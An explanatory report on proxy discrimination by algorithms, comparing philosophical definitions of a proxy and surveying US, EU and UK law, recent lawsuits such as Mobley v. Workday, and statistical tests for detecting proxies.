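The distinction comes from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2024). Johnson had argued earlier, in *Algorithmic Bias*, that filtering inputs cannot mitigate biases that operate on proxies. The conceptual problem also arises without algorithms. Since the US Supreme Court ruled against using race in university admissions in 2023, universities have had to ask whether they may favour applicants whose parents did not graduate, if their purpose is to admit more Black and Latino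 students.

### Two cases and three accounts

Writers on algorithms often use the term "proxy discrimination" without defining it, and *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that their implicit definitions vary. Hellman sorts the existing definitions into three groups and tests them on two hypothetical cases.

- **The Facebook group.** The law forbids life insurers to use genetic information. An insurer's algorithm receives no genetic test results, but it does use membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease.
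- **Unintentional redlining.** A bank trains an algorithm on data without racial labels, and the algorithm uses postcodes to predict repayment. The bank then turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers.

Statistical accounts define a proxy by how an input relates to the attribute and the outcome. The simplest account counts any input that correlates with the attribute as a proxy. Tschantz explains that this standard is easy to meet, because there are many measures of correlation and each depends on the population. An input might be unrelated to race worldwide, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. An auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label a great many inputs as proxies, so Tschantz treats being a proxy as a matter of degree.

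Prince and Schwarcz count an input as a proxy only if it is useful because of its link with the attribute, so correlation alone is not enough. An auditor can check this by comparing people who share the attribute and seeing whether the input still predicts the outcome. Once an insurer knows who carries the gene, membership of the Facebook group probably doesn't help predict future claims any further, so membership is a proxy. Hellman argues that postcodes would not be a proxy for race on this account. They also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race.

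The second family of accounts explains the link by its history. Hellman proposed, and later criticised, the view that an input is a proxy if it correlates with the attribute and a history of discrimination or injustice explains the correlation. Johnson drops the correlation and asks whether past discrimination against the group explains why the decision-maker, in using the input, picks out the people it does. In Johnson's subtitle, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", the second "intentional" is the philosophical term for mental states that are about something. Johnson thinks a proxy can be about a protected group even though nobody meant it to be.

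Both historical accounts treat postcodes as a proxy for race, since discrimination helps explain why postcodes correlate with race. Hellman expects neither account to treat membership of the Facebook group as a proxy for genetic disease, because people with the disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

On the intentional account, which underlies the US Supreme Court's test for constitutional claims, an input is a proxy only if the decision-maker chose it because of its link with the attribute. Neither hypothetical case qualifies, but according to Prince and Schwarcz, the original redlining did. Insurance textbooks of the 1950s stressed that it was important to know an applicant's race, and after the law forbade racial discrimination, many financial firms refused to serve mainly Black areas instead. Studies later found that these refusals did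 not accurately reflect the areas' risks.

### Does the redlining objection survive?

Hellman's objection to Prince and Schwarcz depends on reading them as saying that a proxy predicts the outcome *only* through its correlation with the attribute. But they twice write that the input's usefulness must derive "at least in part" from its unequal effect on the protected group. Hellman's reading is understandable, because other passages omit this qualification and the article's main example is an input that would probably stop predicting anything once the insurer controlled for genes.

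Suppose a town has two districts with 100 borrowers each. The north has 80 white and 20 Black borrowers, and the south has 20 white and 80 Black. On average, 5 per cent of northern borrowers and 15 per cent of southern borrowers default. The table shows three ways those averages could arise.

| Role of race | White, north | Black, north | White, south | Black, south | Gap between districts within each race |
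|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the whole gap | 1.7% | 18.3% | 1.7% | 18.3% | 0 points |
| Explains part of it | 4% | 9% | 11% | 16% | 7 points |
| Explains none of it | 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% | 10 points |

A blind model given only the district makes the same predictions in every row. If the bank refuses anyone whose predicted default rate exceeds 10 per cent, it refuses 80 of the 100 Black borrowers and 20 of the 100 white ones.

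On Hellman's reading, the district is a proxy for race only in the first row. If "at least in part" is enough, it is also a proxy in the second, where race accounts for 3 of the 10 points. The bank in the redlining case most likely resembles the second row. Hellman says that the predictive power of postcodes is not "entirely (or even mainly)" due to race, so some of it could be. Postcodes are also a crude measure of wealth, so a borrower's race would usually give the bank a little more information.

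The objection therefore holds only in the third row, where race adds nothing once the bank knows the district. Prince and Schwarcz would probably accept that the district is not a proxy there, because they reach the same conclusion in the original version of the Facebook example. In that version, the group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. If an insurer charged members more, Prince and Schwarcz would call membership a proxy for genetic information but probably not for race. Black applicants would suffer disproportionately, but Prince and Schwarcz call that harm "merely fortuitous". Membership would predict claims equally well among people of the same race.

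A historical account could reverse both answers. Unequal access to testing may result from past discrimination, which would make the group a proxy for race. But past discrimination does not explain why the group's members are more likely to carry the variants, so membership would not be a proxy for carrying them. This conflict does not arise in Hellman's version of the case because it leaves out the group's racial purpose.

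Prince and Schwarcz avoid most of the objection by including "at least in part", but the phrase makes their definition very broad. If race helps at all to predict default, then most inputs that correlate with race, including income and repayment history, will owe some of their value to that correlation. An input can still fall outside the definition, as in their discussion of car and home insurance. Critics allege that insurers use credit information as a proxy for race or income. Prince and Schwarcz find this plausible in theory, but say much of the evidence suggests instead that credit information measures how careful policyholders are.

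Sharma, the Upstart employee who proposed a threshold for flagging proxies, objects that definitions referring to the predicted outcome tie an input's status to one prediction task and ignore its overall relationship to group membership. Under such a definition, a postcode might be a proxy for race when a bank predicts default but not when an insurer predicts flood damage. That is inconvenient for a lender who wants a fixed list of forbidden inputs, but it may be the right result if the label is meant for judging particular decisions.

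### A judgement about how to treat an input

Hellman does not think that such cases can show which account is correct, because each account describes a way people use the word "proxy". Hellman suspects that readers who ask whether the Facebook group is a proxy are really asking whether the law should treat discrimination against its members like discrimination against carriers of the gene. Johnson sets out to describe what proxies are, but takes the fact that a case feels "morally dubious" as evidence that it involves one. Hellman thinks that Johnson may therefore be responding to the same moral question.

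Hellman proposes that calling an input a proxy for race should mean that a decision based on it needs the same justification as a decision based on race. Such a decision is not necessarily wrong, since a decision based on race can occasionally be justified.

Whether something should be treated as a proxy depends on the context. A club might let members who miss a meeting appoint someone to vote for them. The appointment makes that person a proxy, regardless of how closely the two members' opinions correlate. If the club's president chose the substitute instead, the rules might still use the word "proxy", but the vote would no longer express the absent member's autonomy, which Hellman takes to be the basis of voting. To identify proxies in discrimination, we likewise need to know what discrimination is and why some traits are protected.

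Philosophers disagree about what it means to treat someone worse "because of" race. Hellman imagines an employer, Jack, who consciously rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously underrates a Black candidate, Jamal, and hires a white one. Jack discriminated by race if "because of" refers to causes, but not if it refers to the reasons he thought he had. An algorithm has no reasons of its own, so on the reasons reading an input counts as a proxy only when a person deliberately chose it. The causal reading is compatible with all three families of account, provided that some causal path runs from the attribute through the input to the decision.

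Hellman accepts the causal view and holds that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently by these traits is especially likely to demean them. An input is then a proxy if using it expresses something similar. Marking down Wellesley graduates meets this standard because people know that Wellesley is a women's college. Favouring applicants whose parents did not graduate does not meet it, even if the university's aim is racial diversity. Postcodes are a closer case, and Hellman finds it plausible that they qualify because people associate them with the history of redlining. Hellman states these views in the draft without defending them.

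Which proxies count depends on one's theory of why traits are protected. Prince and Schwarcz say that laws against using predictive traits exist mainly to prevent certain outcomes, such as people with worrying genetic results struggling to find work, or women who report domestic abuse struggling to buy life insurance. On that theory, the Facebook group deserves the same treatment as a genetic test because using it leads to the outcome the law was meant to prevent, whatever it expresses.

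But this theory is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which depends on why an input is useful. They write that how or why the bad outcome occurs is generally secondary. If only outcomes mattered, the third row of the table would be as objectionable as the first, because the bank turns away the same Black borrowers in both.

### Features that partly make up race or sex

The three families treat the proxy and the attribute as separate, but sometimes they are not. Hellman gives the example of an employer who refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair. Wheelchair use could be a proxy for disability, or it could be an aspect of disability, in which case the employer is discriminating directly by disability.

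Hu (2024) holds, in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, that race is socially constructed and that some of the correlations a learning algorithm finds reveal facts about what being Black socially consists in. On this view, a lender who acts on one of those facts may be acting on race itself.

Many researchers consider experiments that change only the name on a résumé the best way to detect discrimination, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025). If Hu is right, these experiments leave something out. If an applicant's school, address or work history is part of what race is, changing only the name leaves that part of race the same. A finding that names make no difference would then be weak evidence that an employer ignores race.

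Hellman replies that the dispute often has no practical consequence, because if a feature deserves the same treatment as race, it does not matter whether we call it a proxy for race or a component of it. The reply works for wheelchair use, but Hellman concedes that some features could be part of race on Hu's view without qualifying as proxies.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, finds the same entanglement in legal history. In 1920, when federal law reserved naturalisation for white people and people of African birth or descent, a court in Oregon allowed Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant, to become a citizen. The government appealed, and the appeal court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Punjab, was white. The judges used caste, ancestry and birthplace to decide Thind's race, so these facts could hardly be stand-ins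 for a race that existed independently of them.

The article concludes that no inherent quality makes a variable a racial proxy. Courts have counted location and ancestry as proxies but have declined to count certain hairstyles that people strongly associate with race. Developers now make similar decisions when they decide which inputs are acceptable, relying on their own intuitions about race with little guidance from the law.

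Two methods are meant to avoid the need for a definition, but the article finds assumptions about race in both. One estimates how much race influences each input and removes that influence, which assumes that race can be separated from the facts officials once used to assign people to races. The other ignores the inputs and compares the model's outcomes for different groups. Somebody then has to decide how much inequality to permit, and a developer who attributes the permitted amount to innate racial differences builds that belief into the system. Both methods can still produce useful measurements, but a regulator who relies on them has to defend a particular way of classifying people by race and a particular limit on inequality.

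### A combination that nobody chose

Postcodes, support groups and women's colleges are proxies that people can name and already associate with particular groups. An opaque model may instead rely on a pattern that nobody selected or can describe, spread across thousands of inputs.

The answer is still definite under the intentional account: the pattern is not a proxy unless someone went looking for it. An audit could change that answer if we adopt Prince and Schwarcz's broader idea of intention. They allow that discrimination may be intentional when a person knows an algorithm is discriminating and keeps using it.

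Statistical accounts also give an answer, because a pattern can be measured even if it has no name. Tschantz allows several inputs used jointly to count as one proxy, and the test that Prince and Schwarcz describe can treat the whole pattern as a single input. In the earlier example of 100 clues, the number of true clues predicted nothing among members of the same group, so it would be a proxy even on Hellman's strict reading. A pattern in real data would probably mix information about race with information about wealth and much else, so whether it counts as a proxy for race would be a matter of degree.

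To obtain that answer, an auditor needs to know people's race. As before, the comparison is hardest when the pattern identifies race almost perfectly.

The auditor also has to find the pattern inside the model. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) offers a suitable definition, under which a proxy is an intermediate result that both predicts the protected attribute and affects the final output. In its basic form, the definition requires the prediction to be perfect. It applies to unnamed quantities as well as to postcodes, regardless of why they are useful. An intermediate result that happened to identify women would count even if it improved the model's predictions for an unrelated reason. Two programs can also produce identical outputs by different steps, so one might contain a proxy in this sense while the other does not.

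Swisher would skip the search and ask how much the model's final classification reveals about a person's group. This works for any model, however complex. But, like other measures of unequal outcomes, it would also flag a lender that used only income if incomes differed enough between groups.

Historical accounts are much harder to apply. Past discrimination may explain why some inputs correlate with race, while others correlate with it for different reasons, and nobody could trace how thousands of such histories combine in one score. Johnson's account does not require a present correlation, so an auditor who found none still could not rule out a proxy.

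Johnson's theory also allows that an algorithm could explicitly represent the protected attribute, which Johnson regards as ordinary discrimination. The language models that Karvonen and Marks edited may be an example, though whether the internal direction they removed represents race in Johnson's sense is a separate philosophical question.

The constitutive view also depends on interpretation, because someone would have to understand the pattern before they could say whether it is part of being Black.

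The most uncomfortable implication comes from Hellman's own theory, under which a pattern could apparently pick out Black applicants perfectly without being a proxy for race. Nobody associates an obscure combination of phone model, typing speed and shopping hours with race, so rejecting people because of it would seem to express nothing about race. Hellman could reply that the pattern acquires a racial meaning once people learn whom it excludes. But then it would not count as a proxy as long as nobody had found that out.

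*Learning to Discriminate*, which is about tools used in criminal sentencing to predict reoffending, reaches a different conclusion about perfect proxies. On some explanations of why discrimination is wrong, using a tool that had learned a perfect proxy for race would probably be worse than using a traditional tool that tracks race imperfectly. These explanations can apply even if no one recognises the pattern.

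A learned pattern may also match no existing group. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* warns that algorithms can create new classes of people, whom institutions then treat differently. Swisher draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea that categories change the people placed in them to describe how such a class can become real in its effects. For example, borrowers whom a model labels high-risk pay more interest, which makes them more likely to get into financial trouble. If the new class cuts across race and sex, the pattern is not a proxy under any of these accounts, because it does not stand in for an attribute the law already protects.

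## How does the law treat a model that discriminates through proxies?

No statute settles which account of proxies is right, and judges ask narrower questions. Judges in the United States mainly ask why someone adopted a rule, while judges in Europe also ask how closely the rule matches the protected attribute. The two questions can lead to different rulings on a model that finds a proxy by itself.

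### "Because of" or "in spite of"

The leading US case on intent, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), concerned a state law that put veterans ahead of everyone else for civil-service jobs. More than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, and legislators could easily foresee that the preference would mostly help men. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It held that to prove unconstitutional discrimination, a challenger must show that officials acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

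*Feeney* binds public bodies, but courts ask much the same question about private employers accused of disparate treatment. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old shortly before his pension rights were due to become secure. The Supreme Court held that firing someone to save pension costs is not in itself age discrimination, because those rights depended on years of service. It added that an employer may be discriminating by age if it uses pension status as a proxy for age and targets workers because it assumes they are older.

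A trained model fits neither half of the *Feeney* test. If postcodes reveal race and race helps to predict default, training will produce a formula that uses postcodes. Nobody selected the postcodes for their effect on Black borrowers, and the calculation has no step in which anyone considers that effect and accepts it. Swisher therefore calls the intent doctrines essentially useless for algorithms.

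That goes too far, because people choose the target and inputs and decide whether to use the result. Swisher accepts that those people can have discriminatory intent. But most of them probably want only accurate predictions. Even if a lender reads an audit showing that its model harms Black applicants, and keeps the model because it is profitable, the lender has acted in spite of the harm rather than because of it.

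US law forbids a lender from giving its model race as an input, even if the lender only wants accuracy, because explicit use of race requires no further evidence of a wish to harm. Two models could therefore make almost the same decisions but face quite different legal tests if one received race as an input and the other inferred it from other data. The second model would face the same test as the first only if a court treated the learned pattern as equivalent to race.

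### A defence based on clean inputs

In 2019 the US housing department proposed adding a review of model inputs to disparate impact law, which does not require intent to discriminate. A landlord, insurer or lender accused over its model could have defended itself by listing the model's main inputs and showing that none was a substitute or close proxy for a protected attribute. It would also have had to show that the model predicted credit risk or served a similar valid purpose. Two other defences covered standard models supplied by a recognised outside company and models that a neutral expert had validated.

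The first defence had the same weakness that Gillis found in input review generally. In the imaginary town where district and housing tenure together reveal minority status, a lender could have listed both inputs, shown that neither correlates with minority status on its own, and kept using a model that relied on the combination.

The department dropped the three defences from its final rule in 2020. It said they were unnecessarily broad and that it was premature to address algorithms directly while the law on them was still developing. It did not say that checking inputs was the wrong method. A federal court blocked the rule before it took effect, and the department restored its earlier rule in 2023.

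### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had learned from biased data and used information from personality tests and pymetrics, whose hiring games were discussed earlier.

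Judge Rita Lin let part of *Mobley v. Workday* proceed in 2024. A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she decided only which claims Mobley could try to prove.

Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools could detect Mobley's race and age, since he had given them his degree from a historically Black college and his graduation year, 1995. But Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because nothing in the complaint suggested that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Mobley had argued that the company knew about the tools' discriminatory effects, but Lin, quoting a federal appeals court, replied that being "merely aware" of such effects is insufficient. Lin's reasoning conflicts with Prince and Schwarcz's suggestion that knowingly continuing to use a discriminatory algorithm might count as intent.

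Judge Lin dismissed the claims because Mobley's allegations did not support a finding that Workday intended to discriminate, but said Mobley could ask to restore them if the company's evidence revealed such intent. That reasoning leaves plaintiffs more room than Swisher's explanation of the dismissal, which is that an algorithm has no intent. An internal message about choosing a feature to screen out older applicants could revive the claims, however complex the model.

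The disparate-impact claims survived. Mobley had to allege a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and connect the two. Swisher warns that the second requirement may defeat plaintiffs when a disparity arises from a hundred interacting inputs, because no single input causes it. Lin did not require Mobley to identify a single input, and accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as the practice. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal employment statute, also lets a court treat a decision process as a single practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An opaque model is a good candidate for that exception, so the requirement may be less of an obstacle than Swisher fears.

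Lin also held that a software company can be liable as an employer's agent if its tools reject candidates or recommend whom to advance. If an employer used a company's spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company would not be liable as the employer's agent, because a spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed Mobley and four other plaintiffs over 40 to notify other applicants and invite them to join the age claim. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal law does not let job applicants bring age claims based on disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken this position. The age claim was still in the case that November.

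A second ruling, in June 2026, dealt with proxies more directly. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleged that the software can infer illness from "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Lin refused to dismiss the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The ruling is only a limited endorsement of the claim, because Workday had objected to the plaintiff's adding it at that stage and had not disputed that the allegations were sufficient, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. Workday says its technology considers job qualifications and ignores protected traits.

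The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In filings summarised by Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, and that employers decide whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not record it. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

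Workday adds that plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence, because most applications fail with or without the feature. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

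If every application had that average chance, about one in 2,700 people who made 100 applications would fail every time, as Mobley did. That is unusual enough to justify a closer look, but applicants' chances vary widely, and among millions of them some will have such a record without any discrimination. To show that the software is responsible, the plaintiffs will need to compare similar applicants whom it did and did not score, and to know their race and age.

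### Sirius XM and State Farm

Arshon Harper sued an employer, Sirius XM, rather than iCIMS, which supplied its screening tool. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Artificial Intelligence Bias*, he says that Sirius XM rejected him for all but one of about 150 jobs, and his August 2025 complaint alleges both intentional and unintentional race discrimination. According to Swisher, the complaint alleges that the tool relied on facts that correlate with race, including schools, employment history and postcodes.

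A reviewer would suspect these inputs first. But to prove intent, Harper would have to show that someone at Sirius XM wanted them because of their link with race. Sirius XM asked the court to rule in its favour on the written claims alone. PacerMonitor, a service that tracks court filings, lists the company's last reply on 12 March 2026. The case was still pending that August, according to Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026).

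In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's use of a program to predict fraudulent claims put Black customers through more checks than white ones, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall found that they had plausibly connected State Farm's policy with the racial disparities, and she let a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act go forward. She dismissed other claims under the Act because they had not shown how the alleged discrimination damaged their property, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023).

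Insurify's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* reports that the case has reached discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. This stage matters more than the early rulings for a claim about a hidden proxy, because outsiders can measure a disparity but usually need the model and its data to test whether the model relies on a proxy. None of the three cases has yet produced a finding that a model discriminated.

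### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC had supported Mobley in court and cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that this guidance was later deleted.

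The Justice Department took a stricter view of proxies that people choose deliberately. In July 2025 it issued guidance to organisations that receive federal money, saying that neutral criteria are unlawful if an organisation designs or applies them to advantage or disadvantage people by race, sex or another protected attribute. Its examples, mostly from diversity programmes, included asking applicants about "lived experience" and recruiting in particular areas because of their racial make-up.

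The guidance is consistent with *Feeney* and *Hazen Paper*, since in each of its examples someone chooses a criterion because of its link with a group. It doesn't cover a model that learns the same criterion. Suppose one employer favours applicants from certain postcodes in order to hire more Black staff, while another's model marks down applicants from the same postcodes because past recruits from there left early. The guidance treats the first employer's practice as unlawful. The second employer's rule may depend just as heavily on race, but it can be challenged only for disparate impact, and federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing such claims.

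Federal agencies have also been removing disparate impact from their rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its regulations for recipients of federal funds. The federal consumer finance regulator removed it from its main regulation on credit discrimination, and the housing department has moved to delete its own disparate-impact rule.

None of these changes repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so applicants such as Mobley can still sue over race and sex. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so homeowners such as those suing State Farm do not depend on the department's rule. Borrowers harmed by a proxy that nobody intended have the weakest federal protection of the three groups, because the Court has never decided whether the lending statute covers disparate impact.

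Private lawsuits are also a poor substitute for a regulator when the model is opaque. Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, and each sees only their own decision, whereas a regulator can ask a company for thousands of decisions.

A company that finds such a proxy also has to be careful about removing it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. Changing a model before anyone applies is easier to defend than cancelling results people have already earned. But a company that changes its model because of a racial gap may still have to explain why it took race into account, and it now faces less legal risk if it leaves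 the gap in place.

### State laws

Some state laws cover unintended proxies. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whatever the employer intended. It also bars them from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. The rule on effects is more useful for opaque models, because the postcode ban restricts only one input and an employer could comply with it while its model found the same information from other inputs.

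Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have dealt specifically with automated decisions. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected attribute. This is the simple statistical definition, which does not depend on intent or history. The regulations do not specify how close the correlation must be, so employers face the same difficulty as the lenders with their coloured lists.

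California law may apply to people outside the state. Lin ruled in June 2026 that non-Californians who applied for jobs outside California could sue Workday under it, because the company allegedly designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters.

Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Applicants must still prove that discrimination occurred, which is hard when a proxy is hidden among thousands of inputs.

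### Direct discrimination without intent

Direct discrimination requires no intent under European Union (EU) or UK law. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, the computer scientists Hilde Weerts and Reuben Binns and the lawyers Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and Jeremias Adams-Prassl argue that some models therefore discriminate directly even though they were never given the protected attribute. This matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that a practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but can hardly ever justify direct discrimination.

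Their argument starts from cases about human decisions. The EU's Court of Justice treated an employer's refusal to hire a pregnant woman as direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. Marriage can have the same link with sexual orientation. In a country where same-sex couples cannot marry, a credit model that gives married applicants higher scores would discriminate directly against them, even if its developers never thought about sexual orientation.

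Weerts and colleagues turn these cases into two conditions. The model must contain a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to the protected attribute. The model must also use that criterion or combination in a way that significantly influences a worse result for someone in the protected group. The two conditions correspond to Tschantz's distinction between capacity and use. The ability to predict skin colour from a photograph, for example, meets at most the first condition.

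A protected attribute does not influence a decision merely by being part of the background. A British manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended, and she argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had been a man. She lost because the tribunal found that the reason for the dismissal was the break-up.

### How close must the link be?

UK judges treat the use of a proxy as direct discrimination only if there is an "exact correspondence" between the proxy and the protected attribute. This means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group, though not everyone in the group has to be disadvantaged. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not, and no woman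 was worse off than a man of her age, so the policy discriminated directly against men.

The veterans' preference in *Feeney* would not meet this standard, because it disadvantaged the many men who were not veterans as well as women. A British judge would probably agree with the Supreme Court that the rule was not direct discrimination, but would then ask the state to justify it.

The EU court has been less strict about how closely a proxy must match a protected attribute. It held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical or religious signs is not direct religious discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs may be, because some religions require head coverings. Such a ban could also affect someone wearing a large political badge, so it does not match religion exactly.

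Weerts and colleagues think the cases are also alike in that the criterion would not have applied to the claimant but for the protected attribute. A man of 62, for example, would have had a pension if he had been a woman. On this reading, direct discrimination requires a deterministic link between the criterion and the attribute, and a statistical tendency is enough only for indirect discrimination.

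That excludes most of the proxies in the evidence so far. Postcodes are an imperfect guide to race, and although some groups of Dutch students are much more likely than others to live near their parents, students outside those groups do so too. The researchers present their framework as the clearest basis for a claim, but do not suggest that passing it makes a model lawful.

A combination of inputs may also qualify as a proxy. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began admitting girls in a certain year. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age shows that someone is a man, but everyone who attended and is over that age is a man. A model that favoured these people would meet the first legal condition through two inputs that might each pass a review on their own. No court has yet decided how complicated a combination can be and still qualify.

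A pattern that identifies a group imperfectly could still meet the UK standard if the model penalises only extreme cases. In the earlier example of 100 clues, each is true of 60 per cent of the higher-risk group and 40 per cent of the other. A lender that refuses everyone with at least 65 true clues would refuse about 18 per cent of the higher-risk group and fewer than one in a million of the others. As at the swimming pool, the rule harms only part of a group and practically nobody outside it. With a cut-off of 50, the lender would refuse about 98 per cent of the higher-risk group but also nearly 3 per cent of the other, so the correspondence would no longer be exact. Whether the same clues count as direct discrimination may therefore depend on the lender's cut-off.

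But a match in the data would not be enough. Weerts and colleagues examined the Adult census records, in which all 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. They doubt that a court would accept birth in Laos as inextricably linked to race. The group is tiny, and the EU court has refused to presume that everyone born in a country has the same ethnic origin. The refused borrowers would also have to explain why belonging to the group gave them those clues, which is hard if nobody can interpret the pattern.

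The records also contain a much clearer proxy, a column giving each person's relationship to the head of the household. Of 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one were men, and of 2,331 listed as "wife", all but three were women. These two labels cover 45 per cent of the records. Removing gender from this dataset barely changed the algorithms' results in the experiment described earlier. If the researchers left the relationship column in, removing gender took away almost no information about these people's sex.

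### When accuracy is a justification

Proxies more loosely linked to a protected attribute fall under indirect discrimination, which also doesn't require intent. In the case of the Dutch student-finance rule, nobody had to show that officials wanted to target students with a migration background. The government's defence failed because it had no good evidence for the criteria. A more accurate model would have been easier to justify.

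The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers may not use sex to set premiums, even though it helps to predict claims. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still allow factors that correlate with sex, provided they are risk factors in their own right. For instance, an insurer may charge more for cars with powerful engines, even if more men than women drive them.

This condition resembles Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination, because both depend on whether an input is useful apart from its link with the attribute. The condition is easy to apply to engines but much harder to apply to a model that combines thousands of inputs, where part of an input's predictive value may come from sex and part from driving habits.

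### Using sensitive data to find bias

To separate those parts, an insurer or regulator needs to know people's protected attributes. EU data protection law forbids organisations to process data on race, health, religion or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. These developers may use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

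Sex, age and nationality are not on the list of specially protected data, so developers did not need this exception to test for bias on those grounds. UK data protection law already allows organisations to process data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, subject to safeguards.

The AI Act's exception allows developers to collect sensitive data such as race, but it does not require applicants to provide it, and people who distrust a lender may decline. Many US lenders are not allowed to ask for this information, so Coots and colleagues had to estimate borrowers' race and gender.

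## What tests could replace a review of individual inputs?

An auditor who has data on people's race or sex can test a model instead of judging its inputs by eye. Some of the proposed tests measure what the inputs reveal about those attributes, while others trace the model's calculations or use only its decisions. The tests require different kinds of access, and one that suits a short decision tree may be useless for a neural network.

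### Measuring what the inputs reveal

The simplest test measures the association between each input and the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues applied it to the Adult census records using mutual information, which they describe as 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when they are interchangeable. The score for sex and a person's relationship to the head of the household was only 0.271, although "husband" and "wife" identify sex almost perfectly. The measure averages over everyone, including the many people in categories such as "unmarried" that contain both sexes.

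Sharma's test avoids this averaging by finding the range of an input's values in which a group is most concentrated. The difficulty is deciding how much concentration is too much. Suppose a lender flags an input whenever group members make up at least 95 per cent of the applicants in some range, which means odds of at least 19 to 1. If the group makes up half of all applicants, the odds of membership start at 1 to 1, so the input has to multiply them by 19. If the group makes up 3 per cent, the odds start at 3 to 97, and the input has to multiply them by about 614.

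Sharma instead fixes the multiplier, B, and lets the threshold, T, vary with the group's overall share, π:

T / (1 − T) = B × π / (1 − π)

Solving for T gives the formula quoted earlier.

Sharma tried the test on 10,000 artificial records in which the group made up 20 per cent of people. With B set at 19, the threshold was 83 per cent. The table gives results for the most revealing version of each kind of input.

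| How the input reveals the group | Highest group share in any range | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group share rises steadily with the input | 95% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Group is concentrated in one range | 91% | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| One rare value reveals the group | 92% | 0.51 | 0.19 |

All three inputs exceed the threshold, but an auditor relying on AUC or correlation would probably have noticed only the one in the top row. On the Adult records, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women.

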